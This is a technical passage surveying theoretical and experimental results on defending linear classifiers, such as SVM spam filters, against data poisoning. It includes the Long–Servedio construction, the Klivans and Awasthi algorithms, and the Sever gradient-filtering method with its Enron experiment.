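These results apply to poisoning because an attacker who only changes labels can create such data. But they describe the hardest input distributions, and some distributions are much easier. If the inputs are Gaussian, polynomial-time algorithms can get within a constant factor of the best linear classifier's error. However, *Near-Optimal Cryptographic Hardness of Learning With Homogeneous Halfspaces Under Gaussian Marginals* (Huang and Juba, 2026) shows that, if a standard cryptographic problem is hard, no polynomial-time algorithm can always come within $1/(\ln d)^{1/2+c}$ of the best error, for any $c>0$. In the paper's hard cases, even the best linear classifier is only slightly better than guessing, so the result is less worrying for data that a linear classifier fits well.

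### How a few points mislead a convex loss

Practical learners avoid the hard problem by minimising a convex substitute such as the hinge loss. Long and Servedio's 2011 paper, *Learning large-margin halfspaces with more malicious noise*, showed that a little poison may be enough to defeat this approach. The following example uses their construction.

Suppose there are 1,000 clean examples, all labelled $+1$, with 900 at $(0,1)$ and 100 at $(0.1,0)$. The attacker adds 15 examples at $(1,0)$ and 15 at $(0,1)$, all labelled $-1$. The table compares two models on the combined data.

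| Model $\theta$ | Training mistakes | Hinge loss at $(0.1,0)$ | Hinge loss at $(1,0)$ | Clean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(10,1)$ | 30 | 0 | 165 | 0% |
| $(-1,1)$ | 115 | 110 | 0 | 10% |

Both models have the same loss at $(0,1)$, so SVM training selects the second one, although it makes nearly four times as many mistakes. The poisoned points at $(1,0)$ are ten times as far from the origin as the clean points they oppose, so each has ten times as much influence on the first parameter. If the loss counted mistakes instead, every point would have the same influence.

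Long and Servedio prove that every learner of this type has the same weakness, including those with the usual forms of regularisation. Suppose all inputs have length at most 1 and every clean input is at least $\gamma$ from the true boundary. Then there is a distribution on which an attacker who controls a share $16\alpha\gamma$ of the data can almost always push the error above $\alpha$. For $\alpha=5\%$ and $\gamma=0.01$, that share is 0.8%. They also give an efficient algorithm that doesn't minimise a convex loss, but it tolerates only slightly more poison: the improvement is a factor of order $\sqrt{\ln(1/\gamma)}$.

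### What assumptions about the inputs make possible

*Learning Halfspaces with Malicious Noise* (Klivans, Long and Servedio, 2009) starts from a simple learner that multiplies each input by its label and uses the average as the model. Poisoned points do the most harm to this average when they all pull in roughly the same direction, but this also makes the data vary unusually widely along that direction. The paper's algorithm therefore finds the direction of greatest variance and, if the variance is unusually large, deletes the points that lie far out along it. It repeats this until no direction has unusually large variance. Some poison may survive, but its effects are too scattered to move the average far.

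The proof assumes the clean inputs are spread uniformly over a ball. A second version, which combines many weak classifiers, allows any isotropic log-concave distribution. Such a distribution has mean zero, variance 1 in every direction, and a density whose logarithm is concave. Examples include suitably rescaled Gaussian distributions and uniform distributions over convex shapes.

*The Power of Localization for Efficiently Learning Linear Separators with Noise* (Awasthi, Balcan and Long, 2013) improved the tolerance to a constant times $\alpha$ for the same class of distributions. At each stage, its algorithm uses only the inputs in a narrow band around the current decision boundary, reduces the weight of outliers there, and minimises a hinge loss rescaled to the width of the band. The classifiers still under consideration nearly always agree outside the band, so the next classifier only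 has to be moderately accurate inside it to cut the total error by a constant factor. The band then narrows for the next stage.

The table gives the share of poisoned training data that each method tolerates. The last column is for a target error of 5% and 5,116 features, with every unknown constant set to 1.

| Method | Clean inputs | Tolerated share $\eta$ | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated random subsamples | any | $\alpha/d$ | 0.001% |
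| Averaging, with near-duplicates removed | uniform on a ball | $\alpha/(d\ln(d/\alpha))^{1/4}$ | 0.3% |
| Klivans and colleagues | uniform on a ball | $\alpha^2/\ln(d/\alpha)$ | 0.02% |
| Klivans and colleagues | isotropic log-concave | $\alpha^3/\ln^2(d/\alpha)$ | 0.0001% |
| Awasthi and colleagues | isotropic log-concave | $\alpha$ | 5% |
| Limit for any deterministic learner | any | $\alpha/(1+\alpha)$ | 4.8% |

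The 5% for Awasthi and colleagues exceeds the theoretical limit, so their true constant must be less than 1. For uniform inputs, the 2009 formula depends far less on $d$ than the older one, yet gives a smaller number here. With constants of 1, it is better than the older formula only above about two billion features. The real constants could move this threshold a long way in either direction, so a defender cannot choose between the two methods from the formulas alone.

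For log-concave inputs, an efficient algorithm can match the theoretical limit up to a constant factor. Word counts do not satisfy this assumption, because they are whole numbers and mostly zero. The proofs also need the inputs to be anti-concentrated, meaning that only a small share of them lie very close to any given hyperplane. Yes-or-no features can badly violate this condition. If every feature is independently $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, half of all inputs lie exactly on the hyperplane $x_1=x_2$.

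Chandrasekaran, Klivans and colleagues (2025), in *A Fully Polynomial-Time Algorithm for Robustly Learning Halfspaces over the Hypercube*, found the first polynomial-time algorithm for such inputs that withstands nasty noise. It first identifies the few features with the most influence on the label. The many remaining features each matter little, so their combined effect behaves almost like Gaussian noise, and the algorithm can use methods developed for continuous data. (If the remaining features hardly matter at all, it fits a classifier to the influential ones by linear programming.)

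The error is at most of order $\eta^{1/c}$, where $\eta$ is the corrupted share and $c$ is a constant, plus a term that the learner can make as small as it likes. For changed labels, the proof gives $c=25$, though Chandrasekaran and colleagues say it may be possible to improve this. With 1% of the labels changed, $0.01^{1/25}$ is 0.83, so the guarantee is worse than guessing. Lowering it to 10% would require $\eta = 10^{-25}$, which is less than one label in any dataset that could exist. The result is a major theoretical advance because earlier algorithms with comparable error needed time exponential in a power of the inverse accuracy, but it doesn't yet provide a usable certificate. It also assumes that the features are independent and equally likely to take either value, which is not true of words in emails.

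A defender usually cannot tell whether such assumptions hold. *Efficient Testable Learning of Halfspaces with Adversarial Label Noise* (2023) gives an algorithm that tests its own sample. If the clean inputs are Gaussian, the sample almost always passes. Whenever a sample passes, the error guarantee holds, even if the inputs are not exactly Gaussian. The guarantee covers only attackers who change labels but not inputs.

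### Sever: looking for outliers among the gradients

In *Sever*, Diakonikolas and colleagues apply the idea of searching for a suspicious direction to almost any learner. They look for outliers among the gradients, which measure how each example pulls on the model, rather than among the inputs. Sever repeats four steps:

1. Train a model on the current data in the usual way.
2. Compute the gradient $g_i$ of each example's loss at the trained parameters, and subtract the average gradient $\bar g$.
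3. Find the direction $v$ along which these gradients vary most, and give each example the score $\big(\langle g_i-\bar g,\,v\rangle\big)^2$.
4. If the total score is too large, remove high-scoring examples and go back to the first step. Otherwise, keep the model.

Finding the direction takes one standard matrix computation per round, so Sever costs little more than a few ordinary training runs.

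Harmful poison must show up along some direction in the gradients, because it has to move their average away from the clean average. Without regularisation, the gradients of all the training data, including the poison, average to zero at the trained model. If the clean gradients also average close to zero, the model is nearly optimal for the clean data and the attack has failed.

Suppose 1% of the examples are poisoned and they move the average by 0.5 in some direction. The poisoned gradients must then lie, on average, 50 units from the clean ones in that direction. This alone adds about $0.01\times50^2=25$ to the variance. If clean gradients have a variance of 1 in every direction, the poison is easy to see. In general, if a share $\eta$ of the examples is poisoned and the total variance along a direction is $V$, the poison can have moved the average in that direction by at most

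$$\sqrt{\frac{\eta V}{1-\eta}}.$$

The number of features does not appear in this formula. A filter that measures only the length of each gradient does much worse when there are many features. With 5,116 features and a variance of 1 in each, a typical clean gradient is about 72 units from the average, so a poisoned gradient 50 units away doesn't look unusual. The filter can detect it only by measuring distance along the right direction.

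### What the theorem guarantees

The version of Sever in the proof removes examples at random, with probability proportional to their scores. When the variance is too large, poisoned examples account for at least half of the total score, so each round removes on average at least as many poisoned examples as clean ones. With probability at least 90%, Sever therefore removes at most 11 examples for every one the attacker corrupted.

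The theorem covers nasty noise and has two conditions, which must hold for every allowed model:

- The gradients of the clean examples have variance at most $\sigma^2$ in every direction.
- Their average is within $\sigma\sqrt\eta$ of the true average over the whole distribution.

With probability at least 90%, Sever then returns a model at which the size of the true average gradient is at most of order $\sigma\sqrt\eta$, apart from any error in the training itself. If the loss is convex and the parameter vector has length at most $r$, the expected loss is within order $r\sigma\sqrt\eta$ of the lowest possible. The gradient guarantee also covers non-convex losses, but a small gradient does not imply a low loss in that case.

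For an SVM, Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that the test hinge loss exceeds the best possible by at most order $\eta^{1/4}$. The exponent comes from balancing two errors that depend on the maximum length allowed for the parameter vector. Limiting the length to $r=\eta^{-1/4}$ raises the best achievable loss by order $\eta^{1/4}$, and the remaining poison adds order $r\sqrt\eta$, which is also $\eta^{1/4}$. The proof requires bounded variance of the inputs in every direction, anti-concentration, and a training set of order $d\ln(d/\eta)/\eta$ examples.

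### The spam experiment

Diakonikolas and colleagues tested Sever on Enron against poison generated with many settings of Koh and colleagues' attack. They compared Sever with six alternatives, including the L2 and loss filters and filters based on gradient length.

| Poison | Defence | Highest error |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 3% |
| 1% | Six alternatives | 13.4% to 20.5% |
| 1% | Sever, two rounds | 7.3% |
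| 3% | Sever, two rounds | 13.5% |

At 3% poison, Sever kept the error at or below 7% for 42 of the 48 attacks tested, but did much worse on the other six. In those six, the first model classified some of the poisoned emails correctly with a margin above 1, so their hinge-loss gradients were zero and Sever could not detect them. After Sever removed the other poison and retrained the model, these emails were misclassified. They then did a great deal of harm but also had high outlier scores, and a third round of removal brought the error down to at most 7.4% for all six attacks.

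This is a large improvement on the five filters that Koh and colleagues defeated, which allowed errors of up to 23.7% at the same budget. But the tests give only lower bounds on the worst-case error. The researchers picked the settings that hurt Sever most, but the attack was designed against other filters and did not optimise the poison against Sever's scores. They also added the third round after seeing the failures. An attacker who knew Sever would run three rounds could try to make poison that gets through all three.

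The tested program is also simpler than the one in the theorem, so the theorem does not guarantee the 7.4% figure. The tested program removes a fixed share of the highest-scoring examples in each class for a fixed number of rounds. This share depends on the amount of poison, which a real defender would have to guess.

### Rates or numbers

Steinhardt and colleagues objected in 2017 that theorems on robust learning hold only for particular algorithms and are meant to show good asymptotic performance, not to give numerical guarantees for a given dataset. Sever came later, but the same criticism applies to its theorem. For 1% poison, $\eta^{1/4}$ is 0.32, so even with a constant of 1 the guarantee would allow the hinge loss on Enron to rise by 0.32. Halving this would require one-sixteenth as much poison. The theorem would also require 6.7 million training examples, again with a constant of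 1, and Enron has 4,137.

One reply is that Sever's theorem covers data that an attacker has already corrupted, while the minimax calculation needs the clean dataset. This advantage is real but limited, because Sever's stopping rule depends on $\sigma$, which describes the clean data. A defender who holds only the corrupted data cannot measure $\sigma$ directly or check whether the clean inputs are anti-concentrated. The theorem therefore gives a good reason to look for outliers along directions of high variance, but the owner of a spam filter cannot use it to work out how many emails an attacker could make the filter misclassify. The two approaches can be seen as complementary, and Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote the objection, is also one of Sever's authors.

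Newer theory often has the same limitation. Hu and Duan's *Theory of Continual Learning Against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2026) studies models that learn a series of tasks, and determines which attacks still allow the excess loss to shrink towards zero as the number of tasks grows. Its guarantees concern convergence, not the loss on a particular dataset after a particular number of tasks.

However, part of Sever's argument gives a bound that a defender can calculate. The formula $\sqrt{\eta V/(1-\eta)}$ has no hidden constant, and the defender can measure $V$ on the examples that remain after filtering. For a convex loss, the trained model's average loss on the remaining clean examples exceeds that of the best model for those examples by at most the formula's value times the distance between the two models. If at most 1% of the remaining examples are poisoned, $V=1$ in the worst direction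 and the two models are at most 3 apart, the excess is at most about 0.30. The defender doesn't need clean data or $\sigma$ for this calculation, but does need a limit on the fraction of remaining examples that are poisoned. The bound doesn't cover the clean examples that the filter deleted, and extending it to new inputs again requires training and test loss to be close.
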